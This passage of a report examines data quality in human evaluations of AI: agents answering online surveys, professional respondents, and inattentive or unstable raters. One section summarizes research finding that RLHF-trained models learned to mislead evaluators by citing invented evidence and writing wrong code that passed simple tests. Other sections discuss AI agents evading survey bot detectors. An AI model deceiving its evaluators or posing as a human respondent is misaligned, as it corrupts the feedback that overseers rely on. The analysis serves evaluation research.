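The second preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), used tests that had separated verified humans from three AI agents. Across seven platforms, the share of participants who failed these tests ranged from 6% to 41%, compared with 2.4% of people the researchers tested in person. The Association for Psychological Science reports failure rates of 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and about 40% on Mechanical Turk.

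The choice of platforms can't explain the whole difference, because both teams tested Prolific and Mechanical Turk and the second team got much higher figures on each. One likely reason is that the tests detect different things. Someone who reads the questions and copies answers from a chatbot still fills in the survey by hand, so a detector that looks for automation should not flag them, though a test based on the answers might. Gordon and colleagues also recruited people with high approval ratings, which may have lowered their figures on platforms where the rating still helps identify reliable respondents.

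False alarms matter as well. Suppose a test catches every agent and also flags a fraction e of humans. If it flags a fraction f of all participants, then

share of agents = (f − e) / (1 − e)

If e is 2.4%, the rate measured in person, the 6% on Prolific implies that about 3.7% of participants were agents, and the 41% on the worst platform implies about 40%. But people are probably more careful when they know a researcher is nearby than when they are at home. If 6% of ordinary online participants fail the tests through carelessness, the estimate for Prolific drops to zero. On Mechanical Turk, humans would have to fail about 40% of the time to produce the result without any agents. Such a high rate may be possible, since 47% to 61% of Kay's participants there failed at least one common check, although those checks were different.

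Gordon's figures could instead be too low if the detector missed some AI agents. In a trial, it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents (25 each from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and an agent made by Prolific) and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. This is good evidence that it detects those five agents, but weaker evidence that it would detect one designed to evade it. The human sample was also small enough that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 40, so all the flagged responses outside Mechanical Turk could have come from humans.

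A third test suggests that agents were rare on Prolific. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory. One check asked participants to type four numbers that appeared one after another in a short video. AI agents passed this check in 17% of 240 runs, while 98% of Prolific participants passed, according to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026). Even if every human passed, agents like these could make up at most 2% to 3% of the Prolific sample, because a larger share would have pushed the pass rate below 98%. The limit would be higher for agents better at reading video.

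The evidence suggests that agents made up at most a few percent of responses on the better panels when these teams tested them. Mechanical Turk was much worse on every measure, but it closed in September 2026. Some of its users have presumably moved to other platforms, so the figures for those platforms could change.

Even if agents make up only a few percent of respondents, they can matter in a close comparison. If agents choose system A 30 percentage points more often than valid participants do, a 1% share of agents raises A's win rate by 0.3 points, and a 6% share raises it by 1.8 points.

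### The dispute over the evidence

Westwood's paper in *PNAS* started a debate in the journal. Van der Stigchel and colleagues (2026) asked whether online behavioral research, which includes experiments as well as surveys, would face the same problem as online surveys. Westwood and Frederick (2026) replied that there was empirical evidence of "real and substantial" contamination by AI, and reported how many responses they had flagged.

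In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that this work conflates three cases: a person uses a language model to help with some answers, a person gives an agent a link to a survey and the agent completes it, and agents operate on a panel with no human involved, maintaining their accounts and taking study after study. They accept that Westwood demonstrated the second but say that nobody has demonstrated the third. They argue that panels such as Prolific and Connect can spot agents by following accounts over time and looking for unusual patterns across many surveys.

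They also criticize the evidence for actual contamination. As far as they can tell, Westwood and Frederick did not apply known methods of discouraging and detecting model use before counting suspicious responses, so a typical researcher would probably see a lower rate. They add that Westwood withheld his code, and that Westwood and Frederick did not provide their questionnaire, sampling method or analysis. They published the letter themselves after *PNAS* rejected it in May 2026. Gordon co-wrote the letter, and Rothschild used to advise Prolific.

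Westwood makes a similar complaint about Gordon's study, which he turned down an invitation to work on. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and that outsiders couldn't verify the results without access to the detector. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific and a third once advised it. The other authors, all academics, said the company had not paid them. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data at the University of California, Davis, and had no part in the work, called the study "rigorous".

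Neither side can fully check the other's work, but secrecy weakens Gordon and colleagues' main claim more than Westwood's. Westwood claims that an agent can pass the usual checks, and other researchers can test that by building their own agent. Gordon and colleagues claim that agents are almost absent from most platforms, which depends on the detector missing few of them. Prolific says it keeps some details secret because publishing them would help cheaters. That is reasonable for a security tool, but others have to take the low figures partly on trust.

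The two sides disagree less about the present than their papers' titles suggest. Westwood acknowledges that people who rush through surveys for money are probably still the most common problem. Litman thinks the current threat is exaggerated but says it could soon become real. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

### What to ask a platform

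A buyer should first find out where the participants come from. Some companies pass a study on to other suppliers, and Qualtrics did not tell Douglas and colleagues which platforms it had used. If a company can't name its suppliers, it probably can't describe their identity checks either. The buyer should also ask whether the platform checks identity again after sign-up, since people sell accounts, and what leads it to remove a participant. A high approval rating is not enough assurance if researchers on the platform rarely reject submissions.

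If the platform advertises a detector, the buyer needs to know what share of agents it misses and what share of humans it wrongly flags. The buyer should also ask which agents the company tested, how recently, and who ran the test. Independent tests may become easier to find. DeLuca (2026) presented CloudResearch's plans for a contest in which judges from MIT would give detectors 500 surveys completed by humans and 500 by each competing agent. The judges would not reveal which were which, and both error rates would count equally. A detector that flagged none of the 500 human surveys would probably wrongly flag fewer than 0.6% of humans in general, a much tighter limit than Prolific's 124 human surveys allow.

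Recent results from other researchers are more useful than a platform's own statistics. The Survey Data Quality Lab, a public website that builds on work by Celebi and colleagues, collects pass rates for different platforms on attention checks, the video test, typing patterns and duplicate devices. Researchers choose whether to submit their results, so the figures may not be typical.

Researchers can also run a small test before committing to a platform. Celebi and colleagues recommend recruiting broadly for a short first study, then inviting only the participants who did well to the main one, which requires a platform that lets researchers invite the same people back. This suits tasks that need careful annotators, but it is riskier when participants are supposed to represent the public, because the people who pass may differ from those who don't.

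Finally, a buyer should read the terms of any guarantee. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* promises twice the cost of a submission, including the participant's reward, the platform fee and tax, if an AI agent completed it. Prolific pays in credits for future studies, and only when its own bot detector gives the submission its lowest rating, "low authenticity". It does not accept other evidence, such as a researcher's suspicion or a result from another detector. The guarantee therefore does not cover agents that get past both Prolific's entry checks and its detector.

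Prolific's guarantee does not cover people who paste in answers from a chatbot. Prolific has a separate check for that, but it works only on free-text answers, and its results do not count under the guarantee. The study must also use one of four tools (Qualtrics, LimeSurvey, Pavlovia or Prolific's Task Builder) with the bot detector switched on, so an evaluation that runs entirely on a developer's own chat page would not qualify. Researchers in Italy, Spain and Brazil cannot use the guarantee. Prolific also advises against using the detector in studies that require assistive technology, because it may wrongly flag participants who use that technology.

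If 500 responses cost $1,500 and the detector flags five, the researcher receives $30 in credits. That is enough to replace the five responses, but not to compensate for a wrong result.

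## Professional respondents

A platform can verify the identity of everyone on its panel and still send researchers the same few thousand people repeatedly. Participants who depend on study payments check for new studies often, so they can fill the places before occasional participants log in. As a result, professional respondents account for a much larger share of the data than of the panel.

### How concentrated the work is

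The most detailed figures come from Mechanical Turk. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) used the records of TurkPrime, a company that helped researchers run studies there. The most active 5.7% of workers completed 42% of the tasks, while the 72% who had completed fewer than 1,000 tasks did 12%. By this estimate, fewer than 5,000 Americans accounted for close to half of study participation each year.

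Ordinary survey panels also get many of their responses from a small share of their members. *Professional respondents in non-probability online panels* (Hillygus, Jackson and Young, 2014) cites a 2006 industry study in which fewer than 1% of the members of the ten largest American panels completed 34% of the questionnaires. It also cites a study of 16 American and British panels whose members belonged to four panels on average, so changing panel suppliers may not bring in new people.

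Heavy participation also occurs on Prolific. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, report 712,930 submissions by 408 participants in just over three years, about 1,750 each. These participants are not typical, because they had to have completed more than ten studies, use ChatGPT weekly and agree to donate records twice. The count also includes studies they abandoned or did not qualify for. But in a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific participants, which required no minimum experience, people with fewer than 100 approved submissions still made up a smaller share of the sample than of the active panel.

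### How many people a study can reach

To estimate how many workers a laboratory could reach, Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, borrowed a method that ecologists use to count fish. The ecologist catches some fish, marks them, returns them to the lake and later checks how many of a second catch have marks. If n₁ people take part in one study, n₂ in another and m in both, the simplest version of the estimate is

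population = n₁ × n₂ / m

Stewart and colleagues used a more elaborate version that allows for people joining and leaving. They applied it to 114,460 sessions completed by 33,408 people for seven laboratories. In any three months, a typical laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers, although Amazon advertised 500,000. It took about seven months for half of the workers to leave and be replaced.

Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, object that this method assumes everyone is equally likely to take part. Suppose a pool contains 100 people who take every study and 900 who take one in ten. Each study then attracts about 190 people, and about 109 take any given pair of studies. The formula gives a population of 331 instead of 1,000, because the most active people make up most of the overlap. Stewart and colleagues had checked for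 this by leaving out the most frequent participants, and their estimate barely changed. But Difallah and colleagues argue that the people who remain still differ too much in how active they are.

In one study, researchers posted a 30-second survey every 15 minutes for 28 months and let each worker answer once every 30 days. They used how often the 39,461 respondents came back to estimate how many other workers had never answered. They estimated that there were about 178,800 workers over the full period, with only about 2,450 available at any moment. A more cautious method gave a minimum of about 97,600 workers over the period.

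So 7,300 is much too low as a count of everyone who used the platform. But for a study that fills in an afternoon, the number of people available at the time matters more than the total, and Difallah and colleagues estimate that the number available is even smaller than 7,300.

A small pool makes repeat participation hard to avoid. If two studies each recruit 1,000 people at random from a pool of 7,300, about 137 people will take both, and the real overlap will be larger because active participants are more likely to take both. Stewart and colleagues found that 36% of workers had taken part in studies by more than one of the seven laboratories. When a second study confirms the first, some of the agreement may come from the same people answering twice.

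### Familiarity with a task

Participants can become so familiar with a common test that it no longer measures what it was designed to. The Cognitive Reflection Test has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. Robinson and colleagues gave it to a standard sample, who had completed more than 100 tasks with at least 95% approval, and to newcomers with fewer than 50 tasks. In their first experiment, 75% of the standard sample had seen the test before, compared with 28% of newcomers. The standard sample averaged 2.0 correct answers and the newcomers 1.3. The gap was wider in a second experiment a year later, at 2.0 against 0.8. Some of the difference may reflect who stays on the platform, but people who had seen the test before also tended to score higher.

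For *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (2015), Jesse Chandler and colleagues had participants complete 12 experimental tasks and then repeat them a few days, a week or a month later. The average effect fell from 0.82 to 0.63 standard deviations, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*. The drop was largest among people who switched to a different version of the task the second time. The researchers had no direct evidence of the cause.

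If every participant has done the task before, a study needs about 1.7 times as many participants to detect the smaller effect (0.63 instead of 0.82) equally reliably. If only a fifth of the sample had done it before, the average effect would be about 0.78, and a sample about 10% larger would be enough.

Many effects persist when participants already know the task. In *Participant Non-Naïveté and Effect Sizes*, Fung, Hauser and Jacobson (2026) varied whether participants were new to 12 judgement and decision-making tasks, and nine of the tasks still produced the same significant effects as the original experiments. This is compatible with Chandler's result, because an effect can shrink and still be significant.

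Professional respondents probably pose the greatest threat to AI evaluations that depend on participants not knowing the study's purpose. Someone who has already taken part in a study like Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments might guess the chatbot's purpose and resist it, making the model look less manipulative than it is. Experienced participants may also recognize attention checks.

### Answers that change with repeated questioning

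Survey researchers call changes in what people think, know or report caused by answering earlier surveys "panel conditioning". For example, people who repeatedly answer political surveys become more interested in politics on average, perhaps because the questions prompt them to follow campaigns.

Hillygus and colleagues distinguish people who have become experienced by serving on a panel from people who join many panels for the money. In their data, frequent survey-takers were less interested in politics than other respondents and knew less about it. The number of studies someone has taken therefore reflects both panel experience and financial motivation, which can push answers in opposite directions.

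People also learn how questionnaires work. Some of the research that Hillygus and colleagues review found that experienced respondents choose answers that let them avoid follow-up questions. In a safety evaluation, if marking an output as harmful opens a box asking for an explanation, raters paid per task can save time by marking it as harmless, which would make the system look safer. Asking for an explanation after every rating removes that incentive, but it makes the study longer and more expensive.

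Rating AI outputs for months could change people's taste as well. A phrase that seems friendly the first time may be irritating the five-hundredth, so a panel of regular raters might penalize a style that new users like. Raters might instead get used to a style and start to treat it as the standard.

### Misreporting eligibility

Some participants lie about who they are to get into a study. In *Character Misrepresentation by Amazon Turk Workers*, Wessling, Huber and Netzer define this as deceitfully claiming an identity, ownership or behavior to qualify and be paid. According to an abstract quoted in Gelman's *From 2013* (2017), Chandler and Paolacci found in four Mechanical Turk studies that a substantial number of participants misrepresented characteristics that mattered to the research. Hillygus and colleagues mention a panel on which 14% of members said they owned a Segway, when fewer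 than one person in a thousand did.

Lying about eligibility does more damage when the required group is rare. Suppose 2% of a panel's members are nurses and 3% of the others would claim to be nurses to get into a study. Out of 10,000 people, 200 nurses and 294 impostors would qualify, so about 60% of the sample would be ineligible. If half of the panel were eligible, the same rate of lying would make only about 3% of the sample ineligible.

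Respondents who lie about their qualifications are a serious risk for evaluations that need expert raters. A developer might recruit 300 people who claim to be nurses to compare two systems' medical advice, and mostly learn what people without medical training find convincing. The impostors could pass every attention check because they may be reading carefully.

### Organized fraud

Fraud is harder to stop when people cooperate. Leib Litman's team, for example, uncovered a trade in Mechanical Turk accounts. A buyer gets the account's approval rating, registered country and record of past studies, so checks that rely on account history fail. Someone with several accounts can also submit several judgements of the same output, which a researcher would count as agreement between independent raters.

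The respondents Litman's team investigated tended to say yes. This can help someone qualify for studies, but it also makes rare behaviors look common. In 2020, a survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19, but attempts to replicate it revealed serious problems with the data, according to the Association for Psychological Science. A survey about chatbot harms could have the same problem. If a chatbot has given dangerous medical advice to 0.5% of people, and 4% of respondents say yes to everything, the survey result will be about 4.5%.

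Questions about impossible events, such as eating at a fictional restaurant, can identify people who say yes to everything, but not someone who lies only about living in the United States.

### Whether professionals give worse data

The evidence is mixed on whether professional respondents give reliably worse answers, so the decision to exclude them is not simple. Hillygus and colleagues compared frequent and infrequent survey-takers among 1,000 American adults in a 2010 YouGov political survey and found no consistent evidence that the frequent ones were more likely to satisfice.

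Earlier studies have produced mixed findings on whether experienced respondents give worse data. Some found that they took more shortcuts, such as choosing the first option, but a study of 17 panels found that people who belonged to more panels and took more surveys were less likely to behave badly. In a Dutch comparison, Matthijsse and colleagues classed 17% of the sample as professional. The differences between professionals and others disappeared after they accounted for gender, income and how urban an area people lived in.

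*Professional Respondents in Opt-in Online Panels* compared professional, average and novice respondents in four surveys of about 2,400 people each. The professionals were more likely to rush, but no more likely to give the same answer to a whole block of questions.

Robinson and colleagues also found that experienced participants were faster, averaging 12.7 minutes in the first experiment compared with 17.8 for newcomers. In that experiment, 81% of experienced participants and 79% of newcomers passed all four attention checks. In the second, 91% and 79% passed. But on pairs of opposite statements, 12% of experienced participants and 4% of newcomers in the first experiment gave answers about as inconsistent as random clicking would produce. The gap was smaller in the second, at 11% and 8%.

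Speed alone is therefore a poor reason to reject a participant, because practiced participants may know the format and still read the questions. But these studies mostly asked people about themselves, which takes little reading. Rushing probably does more damage when someone has to read and compare two 600-word chatbot answers.

Careful professionals may still misrepresent the public if they differ from it in other ways. In the first experiment by Robinson and colleagues, 48% of the standard sample were Democrats, compared with 31% of newcomers, and 47% were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 30%. Neither group was a random sample of Americans, so newcomers were not necessarily more representative. Hillygus and colleagues warn that removing professionals could make political surveys less representative, because people who volunteer for such surveys tend to be unusually interested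 in politics and the professionals, who are less interested, partly offset this.

### Experience with AI systems

Raters also differ in how much they have used AI systems, which can change a study's results even when every rater is honest and careful. In 2025, Russell and colleagues found that people who frequently use language models recognize AI-written text far better than other people do. The results of a study of whether readers can tell a model's writing from a person's will therefore depend on whom the researchers recruit.

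Online panels may contain many frequent ChatGPT users. In a follow-up survey of 500 Prolific participants by Sehgal and colleagues, 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. Suppose frequent users recognize AI-written text 90% of the time and everyone else 60% of the time. A panel with 63% frequent users would then recognize it about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a population with 30% frequent users. The researcher would overestimate how well that population can spot AI-written text, and a larger sample from the same panel would not correct the error.

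Experienced raters are the right choice when the task requires a skill that comes with practice, such as finding factual errors, applying a long set of safety rules or noticing subtle signs of machine writing. Robinson and colleagues expect experienced workers to be more willing to do complicated or tedious tasks and less likely to drop out of long projects, though they say there is little research on this.

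Professional respondents can also distort claims about how the public will react. A developer who wants to know whether new users understand a chatbot's warnings should not test the warnings on people who have read hundreds of them. A finding that experienced raters recognize fake product reviews does not show that shoppers will. For a general preference test, the best mix of raters depends on who will use the product, and those users may include both beginners and people who have used chatbots daily for years.

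### Safeguards and their costs

A researcher can exclude people who took part in an earlier study by keeping a list of their platform IDs. Asking participants whether they remember the study is less reliable. *Brain power* (Boyes, 2016) quotes a warning from Chandler and colleagues that such reports miss some earlier participants and don't identify those whom the earlier study affected most. But an ID list doesn't cover studies by other laboratories or people who return with another account. Excluding past participants also shrinks the pool. If 7,300 people are within reach, seven studies of 1,000 participants each would nearly exhaust it until new people join.

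Researchers can limit the share of highly active participants by setting quotas based on how many tasks people have completed. Robinson and colleagues suggest giving 70% of places to people with fewer than 1,000 completed tasks and 30% to the rest, or excluding only those with 5,000 or more. Removing the usual experience requirement alone did not work, since 63% of participants in the sample they opened to everyone had still completed at least 5,000 tasks.

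Recruiting less active people can take longer. When Robinson and colleagues invited 100 randomly chosen workers who had completed between 1 and 100 tasks in the past month, 48 finished the study over several days. In their main experiments, newcomers filled the places about as quickly as the standard samples did, but those samples were small. Robinson and colleagues also note that nobody had shown that newcomers do well on long tasks or long written answers. The researchers had ties to TurkPrime, which sold this kind of recruitment, so an independent test would be useful.

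To prevent people from lying to qualify, a researcher can hide the eligibility criteria. The researcher first asks about occupation in a short survey that covers many other things, without indicating which answer leads to further work, and later invites only those who fit. Finding 200 nurses on a panel where 2% of members are nurses means screening about 10,000 people, which would cost $1,000 at 10 cents each. Wessling and colleagues recommend a panel that continuously collects such information and removes people who misrepresent themselves. Such a panel spreads the screening cost over many studies, but it takes time to build. A few questions that only a nurse could easily answer would add some protection, although participants can look up the answers or ask a language model.

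Researchers can also look for fresh participants. Stewart and colleagues found that studies posted in the largest batches drew on a pool of about 11,400 people, while those in the smallest drew on about 3,400. The best-paid quarter of studies reached fewer people (about 6,200) than the worst-paid quarter (about 8,400), perhaps because the most active workers took the well-paid places first. These were not controlled experiments, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the pattern. Where new people are hard to find, new test materials can help, but they make results harder to compare with earlier ones. *Reducing the number of non-naïve participants in Mechanical Turk samples* (Meyers, Walker and colleagues, 2020) describes the available solutions as usually inefficient in cost and time, with mixed results.

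If excluding experienced people is impractical, researchers can at least record participants' experience and report results by group. Useful measures include the number of approved studies, previous work rating AI outputs and how often participants use language models. Recording these takes only a few extra questions, but comparing the groups requires a fairly large sample. With 200 experienced and 200 inexperienced raters, the difference between the groups' preferences has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so such a study could easily miss a five-point gap.

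## Inattention in preference judgements

A genuine participant who is new to studies and honest about their background can still click through a comparison without reading it. Survey researchers studied this kind of inattention decades before anyone evaluated chatbots, and their theory applies fairly well to judgements of AI outputs.

### How people save effort

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, proposed that people often satisfice when finding the best answer to a survey question would take a lot of thought and motivation. Krosnick's *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) developed the idea into a theory. A careful respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgement, and picks the option that fits. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps less thoroughly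 and accept the first answer that seems good enough. In strong satisficing, they skip the search and the judgement and pick something that looks reasonable.

Satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as raters' ability and motivation fall. Comparing two AI outputs is harder when they are long or technical, and ability includes knowledge of the subject. Motivation tends to drop during a session, so the same rater may read the first ten pairs carefully, skim the next twenty and choose the left-hand output in all the rest.

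| Shortcut | What a participant does with AI outputs | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable option | Chooses the reply on the same side every time | Favors the system on that side |
| Judging from incomplete information | Chooses the longer or more confident reply without checking its facts | Favors long-winded or confident systems |
| Rating everything alike | Gives every reply 4 out of 5 | Shrinks the differences between systems |
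| Saying "don't know" to avoid thinking | Marks every pair as a tie | Hides real differences |
| Answering without an opinion | Picks either reply at random | Pulls the win rate towards 50% |

Position bias is the easiest of these to handle. Suppose 65% of attentive participants prefer system A, and a fifth of all votes come from people who always click on the left. A's win rate is 72% if its replies are always on the left and 52% if they are always on the right. If the software chooses the side at random, the win rate is 62%, the same as if those people clicked at random. The researcher can also estimate their share of the votes by subtracting A's win rate on the right from its win rate on the left, which gives 20 percentage points here. This assumes that position doesn't influence attentive participants and that nobody always clicks on the right.

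Random placement doesn't correct for a preference for long or confident replies, because those features stay with the reply wherever it appears. Such a preference is also weaker evidence of low effort than a preference for one position, since a careful reader may choose a longer reply because it contains more useful information.

### Persuasive but wrong answers

Participants can read carefully enough to pass an attention check and still not check facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked people on Prolific to mark errors in AI outputs and told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Some pairs of outputs included one written for a different prompt, and participants rated it below the other output more than 97% of the time. They were much worse at finding factual errors, especially in confident text. When the researchers told the models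 to write assertively, participants marked factual errors in 2.2% of outputs, while the researchers found them in 24.6% of a sample they checked themselves. When the models wrote cautiously, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%.

The researchers mention no time limit, but participants seem to have worked fast. They earned £0.60 per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, they had to read the prompt and two replies and check each reply for seven kinds of error. At that speed, they could easily spot a reply to the wrong prompt but would struggle to look up several facts.

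A second group gave overall quality scores. Factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusals to answer did, and outputs that sounded more assertive tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). This correlation does not prove that assertiveness raised the scores, since better outputs may also sound more assertive.

People who try hard can make the same mistake if they have too little time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers about long passages and 10 student programmers to judge code. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, so someone reading 250 words a minute could read only about a fifth of one in three minutes.

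One study compared answers from models before and after RLHF. Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but it made the wrong ones more convincing. The share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 47% to 70% with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, and from 41% to 65% with one built for the reading task. The share of wrong programs that programmers accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

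Inattention can't easily explain this result. The readers used their full three minutes on the model's answers from before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained model argued more consistently and cited invented evidence that evaluators found more convincing. Its code was also harder to read, so the programmers relied on a few simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed. The models had only 7 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems, but a reader today still can't check a 3,800-word passage in three minutes.

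Later work also found that model-written text can sway people's judgements. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), average plausibility ratings for answers often changed when people also saw a language model's argument for or against the answer. The researchers had chosen the model that wrote the most convincing arguments in a small earlier study, so typical outputs may be less persuasive. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who reviewed labels suggested by a language model often accepted them, but took no less time than people who labeled without help. Some may have considered the suggestions and found them convincing, rather than accepting them to save effort.

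### Attentive people with no settled preference

A participant who has read everything can still give an unreliable answer. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political question, given months apart, were only weakly related on several issues. He concluded that many of these answers were non-attitudes, meaning that the people giving them had no stable opinion.

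Some people have relevant values but form a judgement only when asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. The judgement depends on what comes to mind at the time, so the wording of the question or the form of the answer can change it. In a 1971 experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people often chose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. A chatbot could likewise win a direct comparison but receive lower ratings from the same participants.

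Inattentive participants can produce the same data as participants who are evenly divided. If attentive participants are evenly divided between A and B, A's expected win rate is 50% no matter how many of the votes are random clicks, so the win rate can't be used to tell whether anyone read the pair.

Low agreement between participants is just as ambiguous. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who had passed two attention checks judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and two participants agreed only 56% of the time. Agreement would be about that high if everyone paid attention and opinions on each pair of arguments were split two to one, or if attentive people were split 85 to 15 and half of all votes were random.

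Inattention and the lack of a clear preference need different remedies. An inattentive participant may have a clear preference and would express it in a shorter or better-paid task, so the researcher should improve the conditions and collect the answer again. If a participant has no preference, the researcher should let them say so and record a tie instead of asking for more effort. If the answer depends on which quality of the outputs the participant happens to think of, the instructions should state which quality matters, or the study should ask about each one separately.

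Giving people the same comparison again, with more time and fewer items, helps separate these cases. If they become more consistent, lack of effort was probably part of the problem. If their answers stay unstable, they may have no settled preference. This doesn't reveal every difference in interpretation, because one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply their meaning consistently.

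### Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers often train models on answers that don't reflect real preferences. They looked for unstable answers in two public datasets.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. After the opening message, participants saw up to four replies from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number.

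The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 100 people on Prolific rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer them helpfully. The researchers included many borderline prompts because they wanted to study disagreement.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated replies to nearly identical prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them, or 20%. But the replies were the same in only 65 of the 136, and people may have good reason to score different replies differently. In 44 of those 65, the replies also came from the same model, and these are the cases described at the start of this report.

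Of these cases, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts, and one as a real but unsettled view. In one constructed preference, a participant gave 87 and later 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. One measurement artifact was a high score for a reply that only repeated the user's words.

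They also say that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the 20%. The higher figure seems to come from a much larger set of about 44,000 pairs. Pairing the rival replies to each opening message would produce about that many, since there were 8,011 conversations and four replies make six pairs. If the pairs were formed this way, most of the "conflicts" are just different scores for different replies, which participants were asked to give.

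PluriHarms compared scores for prompts that made the same request in different words. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One participant scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

The comparison with random answers used an inconsistency ratio, which is the variance of a person's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, divided by the variance expected in random groups of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how the person scored.

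The more consistent half, those with below-median ratios, gave the higher harm scores described earlier. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points. The paper's abstract instead gives the shift as 13.2 points, which is the gap between the two halves.

The researchers report that 18.6% of majority verdicts changed when they excluded the most inconsistent participants. This figure comes from a simulation of small studies, in which they repeatedly drew five participants for each prompt. However, the appendix lists 17 changed verdicts out of 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Together these make 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine both comparisons. Removing half of the participants at random would also change some verdicts on borderline prompts, but the researchers do not report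 how many.

### Whether the participants lacked preferences

The PRISM cases show that people gave unstable scores, but not that they lacked preferences. The researchers inferred the cause mainly from the content of the exchanges. They decided that nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about a greeting, so it isn't surprising that they classed all 18 inconsistent scores for generic exchanges as non-attitudes. Careless clicks could produce the same inconsistency, and so could sincere relative judgements, since a polite greeting may deserve a high score next to three poor replies and a middling one next to three better replies. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider makes a person's scores noisier than a simple ranking would.

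The reworded prompts are better evidence, because participants gave absolute scores and saw examples of what 0 and 100 meant. The two scores differed by more than 30 points for 5% of participants on a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, 22% on a pair about finding software flaws, and 24% on the pair about a reactor. If someone scored both prompts in a pair at random, the scores would differ that much about half the time. For random scoring to explain these results, about half of the participants would have had to score the reactor prompts at random, but only a tenth the Goldman Sachs questions. Since these were largely the same people, a fixed group of careless participants can't explain the pattern.

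The inconsistency ratio is harder to interpret because it compares answers to different prompts. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a request for safety advice to a request for dangerous instructions. A participant who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 is distinguishing between them, while one who scores them all near 90 is reacting mainly to the topic. If both participants' scores vary equally overall, the first gets the higher ratio and looks less consistent. Scoring by topic could also explain part of the 13-point gap, because people who score everything on a dangerous topic near the top will have both low ratios and high averages.

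Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They can't observe what participants were thinking, and other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. A single researcher decided which PluriHarms prompts were equivalent. Only seven pairs were suitable, and they treated three of those as equivalent.

They also answer the objection that participants were not paying attention, pointing out that people who passed the attention checks and handled obvious items well were still inconsistent, and that the inconsistency depended on content and wording. Li and colleagues excluded 8 of 108 people for failing attention checks, and the remaining 100 rated clearly harmful prompts 92 on average and clearly harmless ones 7.

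High accuracy on obvious items rules out widespread random clicking but not weak satisficing. These items take little effort, so someone who skims can still get them right and then react to an alarming word in a difficult prompt. Weak satisficing and constructed preferences both predict that wording will matter more on difficult prompts, so a study would have to vary participants' effort to tell them apart.

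Another objection is that a better statistical model of noise could handle inconsistent answers. The researchers accept that such models exist but say that an answer that reflects no preference needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. A further objection is that errors average out in large datasets, but the researchers reply that errors in the same direction don't. They concede that nobody knows how common the problem is across datasets, or whether filtering or weighting participants by consistency would produce better reward models.

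Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers still rely on human judgements for safety training and evaluation, although some people expect human feedback to matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers. They also respond to the objection that the diagnostics cost too much, recommending that researchers repeat a small share of items. If five annotators each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 an item, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They advise putting at least 20 other items between the two showings so that annotators don't just remember their first answer.

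### Designing the task to keep attention

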